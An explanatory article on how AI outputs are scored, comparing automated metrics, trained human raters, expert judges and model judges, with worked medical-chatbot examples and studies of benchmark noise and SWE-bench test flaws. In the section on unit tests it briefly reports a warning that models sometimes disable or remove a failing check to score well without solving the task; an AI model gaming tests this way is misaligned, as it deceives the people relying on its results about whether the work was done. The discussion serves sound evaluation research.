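# Automated Metrics, Structured Human Review and Expert Judgement in AI Evaluation

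## How are evaluation dimensions classed by human involvement?

AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do and how good its outputs are. To evaluate a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, an evaluator usually gives it a set of questions or tasks and scores each response. The score may come from a computer program that compares the response with a stored answer, from another language model, or from people, who may be members of the public, trained raters or professionals such as doctors.

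One overall score is rarely enough, because an answer can be accurate but badly written. Evaluators therefore score separate *dimensions*, each a single quality of the output, such as factual accuracy or tone. Some dimensions need no human judgement at the time of scoring and others need a specialist's, so the reasons a reader might trust or doubt a score differ too.

### Basic terms

A *construct* is the property that an evaluator wants to measure, such as clinical safety. A doctor's rating of 4 out of 5 is a score, and it may not accurately reflect the construct. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a four-level account of measurement from the social sciences. The first level is the background concept, the loose set of meanings that people attach to a word like "safety". Evaluators narrow this to a systematized concept, which is an explicit definition. They then build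 a measurement instrument, such as a questionnaire or a set of scoring rules, and use it to obtain measurements. Two equally careful teams can report different safety scores for the same chatbot because they started from different definitions.

A *rater* is a person who assigns scores. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria for each score, and an *anchor* is a description or example that fixes the meaning of one point on the scale.

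*Reliability* is the degree to which scores stay consistent when someone repeats the same procedure. Ohio University's *Assessment Glossary* takes this definition from the National Council on Measurement in Education, a US body of testing specialists. When people do the scoring, the most important form is *inter-rater reliability*, or how consistently different raters score the same items.

*Validity* is whether a score measures the construct it is supposed to measure. The Council's definition is a little stricter because it applies validity to one interpretation of a score for one use. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review in the journal *AI*, illustrates why the use matters with ratings from satisfied users, which can be a valid measure of how helpful a system seems but an invalid measure of whether its facts are right. A score can also be reliable but invalid. If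 every rater prefers long answers, they will agree closely, but their scores will track length.

### Three classes of scoring

An *automated metric* is a score that a fixed program computes with no judgement at scoring time. Examples are an exact match with a stored answer, a unit test (a small program that checks whether code behaves correctly) and a measure of word overlap with a reference text. In *structured human review*, trained raters follow the same procedure and apply the same written criteria. *Expert judgement* relies on the rater's professional knowledge, with or without a written rubric. This division is a working convention, since no classification is standard and the published ones divide the methods differently.

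A *model judge*, a language model that scores or ranks another system's outputs, falls outside all three classes. No person is involved when it scores, but it does more than apply a fixed rule, and it may grade the same answer differently on a second run.

Most published benchmarks use automated metrics. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, and 40.7% used it alone. Model judges were used in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%, but only 1.8% relied on human ratings alone. Since the sample stops in 2024, it probably understates the present use of model judges.

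Suppose a patient who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks a medical chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. The chatbot replies in five sentences and cites two web pages. The health service that runs it wants the reply scored on four dimensions.

**Format compliance** is an automated metric. The health service requires answers of under 150 words with the sources listed at the end, and a program can check both requirements.

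**Citation correctness** involves two checks. An automated metric covers whether each link opens and leads to a page with the right title. Deciding whether the page supports the sentence that cites it requires reading, so that check falls under structured human review, where a trained rater with a written rule for what counts as support can settle most cases.

**Clarity** is classed as structured human review because trained raters score the answer from 1 to 5 against anchors. The anchor for 5 might be that a reader with no medical training could act on the answer after one reading.

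**Clinical safety** calls for expert judgement. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and together with some blood-pressure tablets it can harm the kidneys. The rater has to know this to notice that the answer left it out. A lay rater may well find the same answer coherent and reassuring, a danger that *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* raises about non-experts and medical text.

### How published schemes divide the field

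*Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* sorts evaluation methods into three tiers by who or what makes the judgement: automated metrics in Tier 1, model judges in Tier 2 and direct human evaluation in Tier 3. Tier 3 includes experts, trained annotators, paid online workers and end users, although the review warns against treating them as interchangeable.

The same review also sorts the criteria themselves, independently of the tiers, into externally verifiable, partly observable and experiential. Format compliance, citation correctness and accuracy can often be checked against something outside the answer, while creativity, politeness and engagement depend on how people perceive them. Clinical appropriateness is harder to classify, and the review treats such domain-specific criteria as needing their own expert frameworks. A criterion can need an expert even when it is externally verifiable.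 Anybody could look up the interaction in the ibuprofen warning, for example, but most people rating the answer would not know to look.

Shimorina and Belz (2021) make a related distinction in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0*, a form for recording how researchers ran a human evaluation. For a *correctness* criterion, such as grammaticality, one can state when an output is as correct as it could be, whereas for a *goodness* criterion, such as fluency, one can only judge which of two outputs is better. Clarity in the chatbot example is a goodness criterion, so its top anchor is partly a convention.

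The schemes differ most in how they class model judges. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how developers report tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. For tests other than multiple choice, it has one set of reporting items for human grading and another for model grading. The human grading items apply to doctors, biologists and lay graders alike, and require the developer to state the graders' qualifications.

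The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, from July 2026, instead classes an evaluation as automated if scoring happens "without direct human judgement of correctness for individual test items". The network consists of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Under its definition, marking an essay with a model judge is automated, as is checking a multiple-choice answer with a program. The guidance excludes what it calls expert capability assessment, in which specialists have to decide whether a system performs at a professional level. According to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US draft on which the network built also covers only automated benchmarks, with guidelines for other kinds of evaluation to follow.

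Other schemes are coarser or use more than one principle to separate their classes. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), a survey of research on computer-generated text, groups crowdsourcing, expert annotation and user studies as human evaluation and treats model judges separately. *LLMs4All* (2025) divides evaluation into basic automatic metrics, advanced automatic metrics, human evaluation and model judges. It separates basic from advanced metrics by what they measure, with the advanced ones covering matters beyond correctness, such as toxicity, but separates the other classes by who or what does the measuring.

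The network uses "automated" for both a word count, which is the same every time, and a model's grade for an essay, which may change between runs. Its guidance asks evaluators to weigh graders whose output varies against rule-based ones, but if a developer reports only an "automated evaluation", the reader can't tell which kind was used.

### The class belongs to the dimension and its protocol

The class of an evaluation dimension depends on the procedure used to assess it, so a list with format under "automated", clarity under "structured" and safety under "expert" would be wrong as soon as somebody changed the procedure. Shimorina and Belz treat the quality criterion and the mode of evaluation as independent, so in principle any criterion can go with any mode. For example, evaluators usually ask people for their opinion of a chatbot's friendliness, but they could also have a program count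 friendly words.

Clinical safety can also be evaluated in several ways. A program could search the chatbot's answer for the phrase "talk to your doctor". Trained raters could work through a checklist written by a hospital pharmacist. A physician could read the answer and decide whether to let a patient see it. A developer could label the number from any of these procedures "clinical safety", even though an answer that passes the phrase search could still harm someone. A dimension therefore has to be classed together with its *protocol*, the full procedure the evaluator uses to get from the output to the score.

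Choosing a protocol for convenience can change what an evaluation measures without evaluators noticing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a decision to automate creates pressure to measure what a machine can score easily rather than what is of real interest. It recommends that evaluators treat automation as an explicit design decision. Reporting that "a model applied the rubric" does not fully specify the protocol, because a model can apply a rubric in different ways. Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, tested five, including giving the model a single rubric and breaking the criteria into separate parts.

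### Structure and expertise are separate axes

Structured human review and expert judgement differ in how much the rater knows about the subject and how tightly the protocol constrains the scoring. Shimorina and Belz record these separately in their datasheet. One question covers whether the raters are domain experts, and others cover their training, the definition they received and the scale they used.

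All the combinations occur in practice. A pilot evaluation by NIST (2025), for example, used general raters under a loose protocol. Ordinary testers chatted with an application and then rated its information on seven-point scales, one of which ran from "inaccurate" to "accurate" with no description of the points between. NIST scored the testers' perceptions separately from its expert annotators' judgements, then averaged the two into one field-testing score. For a meal-planning application, the annotators' labels gave a risk score of 3.56 out of 10 and the testers' perceptions gave 2.03, for an average of 2.80. For an application that discussed television series, the testers' score was higher, at 5.00 against the annotators' 3.58, for an average of 4.29. The two groups answered different questions, so these gaps do not measure disagreement, but readers cannot see the gaps from the combined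 scores alone.

Expert review can also be loosely structured. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), specialists read simulated counselling sessions and rated each whole session from 1 to 5 on qualities such as empathy and partnership, rather than formally counting counsellor behaviours with an established coding system for such sessions. The protocol still had some structure, since the specialists all rated the same five qualities and did not know which model had played the counsellor.

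*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a review of AI-generated social science in which three experts independently passed or failed each piece of research on three dimensions: feasibility, the credibility of its causal reasoning and the consistency of its output. The majority vote decided the result on each dimension.

| | Loose protocol | Tight protocol |
|---|---|---|
| **General rater** | Testers' impressions of an application (NIST) | Trained raters scoring the medical chatbot's clarity against anchors |
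| **Expert rater** | Specialists' ratings of whole counselling sessions (*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*) | Reviewers' pass or fail on fixed dimensions (*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*) |

General raters who follow a tight protocol are doing structured human review, while experts who follow a loose one are exercising expert judgement. Testers' impressions belong to neither class, but they are often the right data to collect when an evaluation is meant to measure satisfaction or trust.

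Reviews by experts following a tight protocol are harder to class. A useful test is whether a trained non-specialist with the same rubric would give the same score. In *ProCARE* (2026), a system that automates medical studies, three clinicians and two statisticians reviewed the study designs, figures and written reports, while the statisticians alone reviewed the code. The reviewers checked the figures for sample-size labels and clinical interpretability. Checking the labels is structured review even when a clinician does it, because any careful person can see whether a chart states its sample size. Deciding whether the chart makes clinical sense is expert judgement because it depends on the clinician's own knowledge.

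Who counts as an expert also depends on the system being tested. *SPHERE* (2025), a template for describing evaluations of human–AI systems, labels evaluators as domain experts, intended users or both. For a tutoring system for students, a teacher is a domain expert and a student is an intended user. For a tool that helps journalists find an angle on a story, the journalists are both.

Experts can disagree even when they follow a strict protocol. Bean and colleagues had specialists in machine learning and language processing code each benchmark paper using a detailed codebook. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their mean agreement across 30 questions was 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

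### Hard cases

People are involved in every class of score, including the automated ones, so some common arrangements are hard to classify. The class depends on who or what scores a particular output. Who built the scoring instrument is worth recording separately.

Unit tests are an automated metric. A programmer decides what a piece of code should do and writes tests for it, and a computer runs them on the code the model produces. With a stable set-up, the same code gets the same result on every run, and there are no raters to disagree. The result still depends on the programmer's judgement in choosing the tests. If no test uses an empty file, a program that crashes on empty files can pass, which is a failure of validity even if the score is repeatable. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models sometimes disable or remove a failing check,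 and so score well without solving the task.

A multiple-choice test with an expert-checked answer key is also an automated metric, since a program does the marking. An error in the key affects every model's marks in the same way, so McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to describe who wrote the key and how it was checked. In their example answer, for an invented test with a grading rubric, two further microbiologists check the questions and rubrics independently, and the evaluators drop the five questions on which the two disagree. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) proposes a similar record for datasets in general, with labels for quality checks by experts, non-experts, machines or nobody.

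The hardest case to class is a rubric that experts write and a model applies. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* calls this Expert-Guided Auto-Evaluation and recommends it where experts are scarce. The experts design the rubric instead of labelling individual outputs. Suppose three doctors write a clinical-safety rubric and a model judge applies it to ten thousand of the chatbot's answers. The review would put the scores in Tier 2, McCaslin and colleagues would call them model-graded, and the network would call them automated. None of these schemes would class the scores as expert judgement, which seems right because no doctor has read the answers.

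A model judge can also influence what goes into the rubric. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025) used a model judge to answer rubric items about plans for analysing health data, and compared its answers with those of expert raters. To make the judge more reliable, the paper removed 7 of the 33 rubric items. These concerned hard-coded values and the distribution of the data, both of which can affect whether an analysis is sound. The score on the remaining 26 items is more reliable but measures a somewhat narrower construct, and a reader who knows only that experts graded the same plans would miss this change.

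*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) tests the experts and the model judge separately. It first measures whether the experts apply the written standards consistently with one another, then whether the model judge reproduces their decisions. The order matters because if the experts can't agree, the model has no settled expert decision to match.

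## What do automated metrics measure, and what do they miss?

An automated metric applies a fixed rule, which is usually a proxy for some quality that a program can't check directly. How closely the rule tracks that quality depends on how the program works.

### How a program turns an output into a score

*Exact match* is the simplest automated metric. A program extracts the final answer from the model's reply, usually by searching for a set pattern, then standardises spacing and capitals and compares the result with a correct answer stored by the evaluator. An identical answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The benchmark score is the average over all the questions. For multiple-choice questions, some programs ignore the written reply and check which option the model assigns the highest probability.

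SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, uses *unit tests* to score models. The research organisation Epoch AI describes how it runs the benchmark in a guide also titled *SWE-bench Verified*. The model receives a copy of a project's code and a description of an issue, and edits the code to resolve it. A program then runs the tests on the edited version. Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the project's later history so that the model can't look up the human fix.

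OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests. Some fail on the original code and pass after a correct fix. The others, called regression tests, pass both before and after the fix, so they catch changes that break something else. The model sees neither set and gets credit only if every test passes.

*Word-overlap metrics* compare an output with a reference text. BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR are the best known, and they differ mainly in what they count as a match. A simple version, word-level F1, combines precision, the share of the output's words that also appear in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the output. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

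In the earlier example, a patient asks a chatbot about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets. The seven-word reference answer is "Do not take ibuprofen with these tablets".

| Chatbot's answer | Words shared with the reference | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You can take ibuprofen with these tablets" (wrong) | 5 | 5/7 | 5/7 | 0.71 |
| "Avoid ibuprofen while on this medicine" (correct) | 1 | 1/6 | 1/7 | 0.15 |

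The dangerous answer scores more than four times as high as the safe one. It differs from the reference in only two words, but those words reverse the advice.

*Embedding similarity* handles paraphrase better. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, designed so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. BERTScore, a common metric of this kind, computes an embedding for each word in its context, pairs it with the closest word in the other text and averages the similarities. The safe answer would benefit because "medicine" and "tablets" have similar embeddings. The dangerous answer would probably still score well, because five of its seven words match the reference in the same order. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* concludes that neither overlap nor embedding similarity reliably captures factual correctness. It recommends overlap metrics where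 resemblance to a reference is a reasonable sign of success.

### Why scores vary when the scoring does not

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, traces most of the variability in AI evaluation to four sources: the format of the prompt, randomness in the model's output, disagreement between raters or judges, and the choice of test items. Scoring with a fixed program removes the disagreement between raters, but the other three sources remain and can be large.

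**Randomness in the model's output.** A language model normally picks each token (a word or part of one) partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this effect in coding agents, models that work in a loop with tools such as a command line. They tested three models, each in two agent programs and at two levels of randomness, and ran all twelve set-ups ten times on SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between a set-up's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If a developer runs a benchmark only once, a gain of two or three points may therefore be due to chance.

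Scores still varied when the *temperature*, which controls randomness, was set to zero. In theory the model then always picks the most likely token, but rounding errors and the way servers batch requests still cause small differences. One model's scores at temperature zero ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. In two of its runs on the same task, the first 93 tokens were identical before the wording diverged slightly. In one run the model then searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while in the other it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

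Lowering the temperature can also change what an evaluation measures. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against doing it just to reduce noise, because it alters the model's behaviour and can bias the score. In the coding results, for example, one model solved 31.4% of problems at its recommended temperature but 20.4% at zero, where its results still varied from run to run.

Repeated runs are a better remedy. At the median spread that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, an evaluator needs about 9 runs per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point improvement at the conventional 5% significance level. Detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 runs, and a 5-point improvement takes two.

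Repeated runs also show how dependable a system is. One agent solved 34.4% of problems on an average attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. Someone who can check the results and retry might care about the 52.9% figure, but someone who needs the agent to work every time should look at the 15.5%.

That experiment used open-weight models well behind today's best, so the exact spreads may not carry over. Even so, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (October 2026) found that 53.9% of the variance in agents' scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration. Higher-scoring configurations varied less, and five runs were enough on average to tell configurations apart.

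**Prompt format.** *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 characters, including commas and hashtags, as the separator between worked examples in a prompt, and changed nothing else. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the scores of three small open models varied by 18.3 to 29.4 points, and the choice of separator could put any of the three first. The score of OpenAI's GPT-4o ranged from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with an @ sign.

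A range like this depends only on the highest and lowest scores. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores was much smaller, at 8.8 points. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites an earlier experiment by Melanie Sclar and colleagues on an older model, GPT-3.5, in which the median spread across formats was 6.4 points but the largest was 56.

Some of this sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the scoring program. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) put the questions from six benchmarks into 12 differently worded prompts. On a test of school science, a standard multiple-choice scoring program gave one model accuracies from 25% to 90% across the prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model judge decided whether each answer matched the key, the standard deviation fell to half a point, because the judge accepted correct answers that the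 program had marked wrong.

A better program can avoid this. For mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used one that simplified expressions and checked whether they were equivalent, and its rankings of the models were about as stable as the model judge's. Consistent with this, *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) found in 140,000 outputs from four models that accuracy differences between output formats depended strongly on whether the program could extract an answer at all.

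Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more a product of the evaluation than a flaw in the models, but their own human check only partly supports this. People judged one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. The verdict was the same under every prompt for 86% of questions on the school science test, but for only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. This is a strict standard, since one different verdict out of 12 breaks it, but rewording the prompt still changed whether the model was right on nearly half of the hard questions.

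*EvalSafetyGap* points out that changing a prompt's wording tests whether a measurement is robust, whereas rerunning the same prompt tests only whether the result is repeatable. *The Wording Effect* (2026) therefore reports a model's worst and best accuracy across rewordings alongside the usual single score.

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its builders could have asked, so its scores depend partly on which questions they chose. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that get 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions right. Even if each model always gave the same answer to a given question, another 100 questions could easily reverse the order, because the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5.

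Researchers usually report this uncertainty as a standard error. For a share *p* of correct answers to *n* separate questions, Miller gives the standard error as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% confidence interval as *p* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Suppose a program finds that 80% of 400 chatbot answers meet the health service's format rules. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/400) = 0.02, so the interval runs from about 76% to 84%.

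The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but benchmarks often include several questions about the same passage. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. An evaluator who ignored the grouping would report a confidence interval about a third as wide as it should be.

Repeated runs reduce the effect of randomness in a model's output but can't make up for having too few questions. In one of Miller's examples, where the questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, having the model answer each one twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds in this example, so reducing it further requires more questions.

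Evaluators comparing two models can also reduce noise by giving both the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems. If two models each solve about half the problems and the evaluator compares only their totals, a gap has to reach about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Comparing them problem by problem lowers the threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

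The appropriate width of the interval also depends on the claim. *NIST's New Report*, published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the choice of questions, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

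### When the tests themselves are wrong

Confidence intervals and repeated runs do not help if the scoring program rewards the wrong thing. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models did not consistently solve over 64 runs. OpenAI found serious flaws in the tests or problem description for 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems (16% of the whole benchmark). In one case, the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a model could fix the issue correctly and still fail because it chose another name.

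OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some tasks. A high score can therefore partly reflect memory of the training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that advice after its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

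### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Code can also pass tests but be unacceptable to maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, published a study of how often this happens. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. The benchmark has 500 problems from 12 projects, and 95 of the problems come from these three.

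The maintainers reviewed 296 code changes written by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They either accepted each change or asked for revisions, and gave a main reason. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written the change, but acknowledges that they may sometimes have guessed from the style. The main analysis used the reviews only of changes that had passed the tests, and counted changes that had failed as rejected.

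Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. To adjust for this noise, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, the adjusted score is 34% ÷ 68% = 50%, meaning they accept the model's changes half as often as the human-written ones. The automated test scores need no adjustment because all the human-written changes pass the tests.

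After the adjustment, the models' maintainer scores averaged 24.2 percentage points lower than their test scores (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise.

The maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons. Some changes had poor code quality, such as wordy code or a style that broke the project's conventions. Others resolved the issue but broke something else, and some did not properly resolve the issue. Tests are supposed to catch the last two, which are functional failures. The results were very similar even when METR counted a change as successful if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

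The tests seemed to reject valid work only rarely. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found valid work among them on only one problem. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI deliberately examined problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely to turn up. METR did not choose its 31 changes at random either, so neither figure is a good estimate for the whole benchmark.

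METR accounted for rater noise with a baseline instead of an agreement coefficient, the usual statistic for inter-rater reliability. An agreement coefficient requires multiple reviewers to rate the same changes, but only scikit-learn had two maintainers, and METR divided that project's changes between them. The 68% baseline therefore can't show how much of the inconsistency came from differences between maintainers. Some of it may have come from changes in a project's standards since it accepted the original code. The gap was also much larger for pytest (43.1 points) than for scikit-learn (18.3 points), but pytest had only one reviewer, so the project's standards can't be separated from that reviewer's own.

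METR's confidence intervals do not account for uncertainty in the baseline. By the standard-error formula above, a baseline of 68% measured on 47 changes has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 81%. A model with a raw acceptance rate of 34% could therefore have an adjusted score anywhere from 42% to 62%. This casts much more doubt on the size of the gap than on whether it exists, because the gap is even larger without the adjustment.

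METR lists other limits. The study covers part of one benchmark and one agent set-up, and newer models might do better. The maintainers worked on old issues without their usual automatic checks, and may have recognised some of the human-written changes. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would usually revise the code after feedback. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code, and suspects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. It also found signs that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but calls this evidence weak.

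### The pull towards what machines can score

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automation can pull evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. SWE-bench Verified shows how this can happen. Its builders needed issues whose fixes came with tests, so a request to make a file easier to read would be hard to include. Developers then compare their models on the issues that remain. In METR's sample, the tests put GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost level, with 61 and 63 passing changes, but the maintainers' reviews showed GPT-5 to be substantially weaker on code quality. A developer who tracked only the test score would have little reason to work on that weakness.

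The network bases its warning on how evaluations are built, and its guidance does not measure how strong the effect is. Bean and colleagues found that published benchmarks rely heavily on exact matching, which is consistent with the warning, but evaluators may also choose exact matching because it suits their question. The network recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample of outputs. It considers automation especially useful for a baseline or a first screen, alongside periodic human review.

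Evaluators still have good reasons to automate scoring, including its lower cost. Bjarnason and colleagues could score 60,000 attempts because they used a program, while METR's four maintainers reviewed a few hundred. Few evaluators could afford the repeated runs that reliable comparisons need if they had to pay people to score them.

Automated scoring is also repeatable. Anyone with the stored outputs can run the scoring program again and, when a score is wrong, can often find out why. OpenAI, for example, traced a failure to the name of one function. Maintainers' decisions are harder to check in this way. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted.

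The third reason is comparability. If two developers use the same questions and the same scoring program, neither gains from a lenient marker, and an evaluator can compare their models question by question. But the rest of the test setup has to stay the same too. When Epoch AI upgraded its agent software, testing environment and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, the models' scores rose significantly. Epoch AI's default chart now leaves out all results from before the change.

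## How does structured review by trained raters work?

People can judge qualities that a fixed program misses, but they also make errors of their own. Two raters may read the same instruction differently, one may mark more harshly than the other, and both may get careless when tired. Structured human review tries to control these errors step by step.

### Preparing the rubric and the raters

The evaluator first defines the dimension, so that raters do not score different qualities under the same name. For the medical chatbot, clarity could mean how easily an adult with no medical training can understand the answer and tell what to do. The evaluator also has to specify what the dimension excludes. "Yes, take ibuprofen whenever your knee hurts" is dangerous advice for a patient on blood-pressure tablets, but it is clear, so it should score high on clarity and low on clinical safety. Raters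 who don't know this rule may lower the clarity score because the advice is dangerous. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* suggests having raters score different dimensions in separate passes, which should also help them keep the dimensions separate.

Raters can differ widely in how they use the scale, and anchors reduce these differences. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists scored Chinese paintings from 1 to 5. The specialists' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of paintings they placed at either extreme ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of this variation may be due to the paintings, since each panel of five scored a different category. But all the specialists had seen reference paintings for every score level, so anchors evidently do not eliminate differences in how raters use the scale.

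For clarity, the anchors might look like this, where "the reader" is an adult with no medical training:

| Score | Anchor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The reader could act on the answer after one reading. | "Do not take ibuprofen with your blood-pressure tablets. Ask a pharmacist which painkiller is safe for you." |
| 4 | The reader could act on the answer, but would have to reread a sentence or work out a word. | "Do not take ibuprofen with your antihypertensive tablets. Ask a pharmacist which painkiller is safe for you." |
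| 3 | The reader would understand the main advice but miss an important detail, such as whether it applies to them. | "Avoid ibuprofen if you take certain antihypertensives, such as ACE inhibitors." |
| 2 | The reader would recognise the topic but not know what to do. | "Ibuprofen may attenuate the effect of antihypertensives, although some patients tolerate short courses." |
| 1 | The reader would not understand the answer. | "NSAID-induced inhibition of prostaglandin synthesis may reduce renal perfusion." |

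Each anchor describes what the reader could do, because raters would have to decide for themselves what a label like "fairly clear" means. Raters will probably find it hardest to choose between 3 and 4, so the rubric could cap an answer's score at 3 if the unclear part would change what the reader does.

Raters need to be able to judge the dimension they are rating and should have no stake in the result. A doctor would be a poor choice to rate clarity, because doctors may not notice that "antihypertensive" is a difficult word. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, used raters with professional experience of the relevant software and excluded anyone who had adapted the tasks or worked on their scoring.

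Training teaches raters to interpret the rubric in the same way. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), which compares human raters with model judges on recordings of voice assistants, three raters first scored the same five sessions separately on eight dimensions. They then met with a moderator, discussed their disagreements one dimension at a time and agreed on how to interpret the ambiguous parts of the rubric. The team left the anchors unchanged and kept only informal notes of what the raters had agreed, so another team using the same rubric might score differently. *EvoCowork* discarded its practice scores, which was sensible because raters who have discussed an item can no longer score it independently.

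Some evaluators also set a qualifying threshold to keep out raters who have not learned the rubric. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) admitted raters only if they reached at least 80% agreement with experts' ratings on five practice questions. Such a short test lets some weak raters through. If each question counts once, a rater who matches the experts only 60% of the time has a 34% chance of getting at least four out of five. With 20 questions and the same threshold, the chance falls to 5%.

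### Collecting the ratings

Raters who expect one system to be better may score it generously, so evaluators hide which system produced each output. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) compared two conversational systems for psychiatric interviews without telling raters the systems' names, the hypothesis, or that the transcripts came in pairs based on the same scenario. The researchers also standardised the formatting and removed turn counts and length data, which might have revealed the system. However, only one rater scored each transcript, so the study can't show whether a second rater would have agreed.

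A rater's standards can also change within a session. People tire, and a mediocre answer may look good straight after a terrible one. Giving each rater the items in a different random order stops these effects from falling mainly on one system, though it doesn't prevent them. *Response drift across frontier large language models* used a balanced Latin square, a set of orders in which each item appears equally often in each position.

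Raters should then score alone. Someone who sees a colleague's score may move towards it, which raises agreement without making either score more accurate. In *EvoCowork*, two raters scored each output, and each had to submit a rating before seeing the other's. In the audio study, raters also didn't see the model judges' scores.

Evaluators can check for drift, a gradual change in a rater's standards, by mixing in items the rater has already scored. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did this with raters who judged how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Their scores on repeated pairs changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points. But different raters agreed much less about similarity of meaning than about similarity of form, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.329 for meaning and 0.606 for form. A rater can therefore be consistent over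 time but still apply a different standard from other raters.

Repeating items works less well if raters remember their earlier answers. Items with a known answer avoid this problem. The same study included pairs of identical responses to catch inattentive raters. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for evaluating translation into two Namibian languages, would include 5 to 10 known good and bad translations in every session. Known answers can also show when a whole group of raters has become more lenient. Measuring agreement between raters would miss this because their scores would still match.

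### From several ratings to one score

Adjudication resolves conflicts between ratings, some of which result from simple oversights. *EvoCowork* sends each disputed requirement to a third rater, whose decision is final. Under the Namibian plan, any translation with ratings two or more points apart would go to an outside academic. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends strict adjudication for objective and safety-critical criteria, such as whether two medicines interact, but preserving disagreement on subjective criteria, where both ratings may be reasonable.

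Evaluators should calculate agreement before raters discuss their ratings. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) does so because the initial ratings show how reliable the rubric is, while ratings made after discussion show only the consensus the raters reached.

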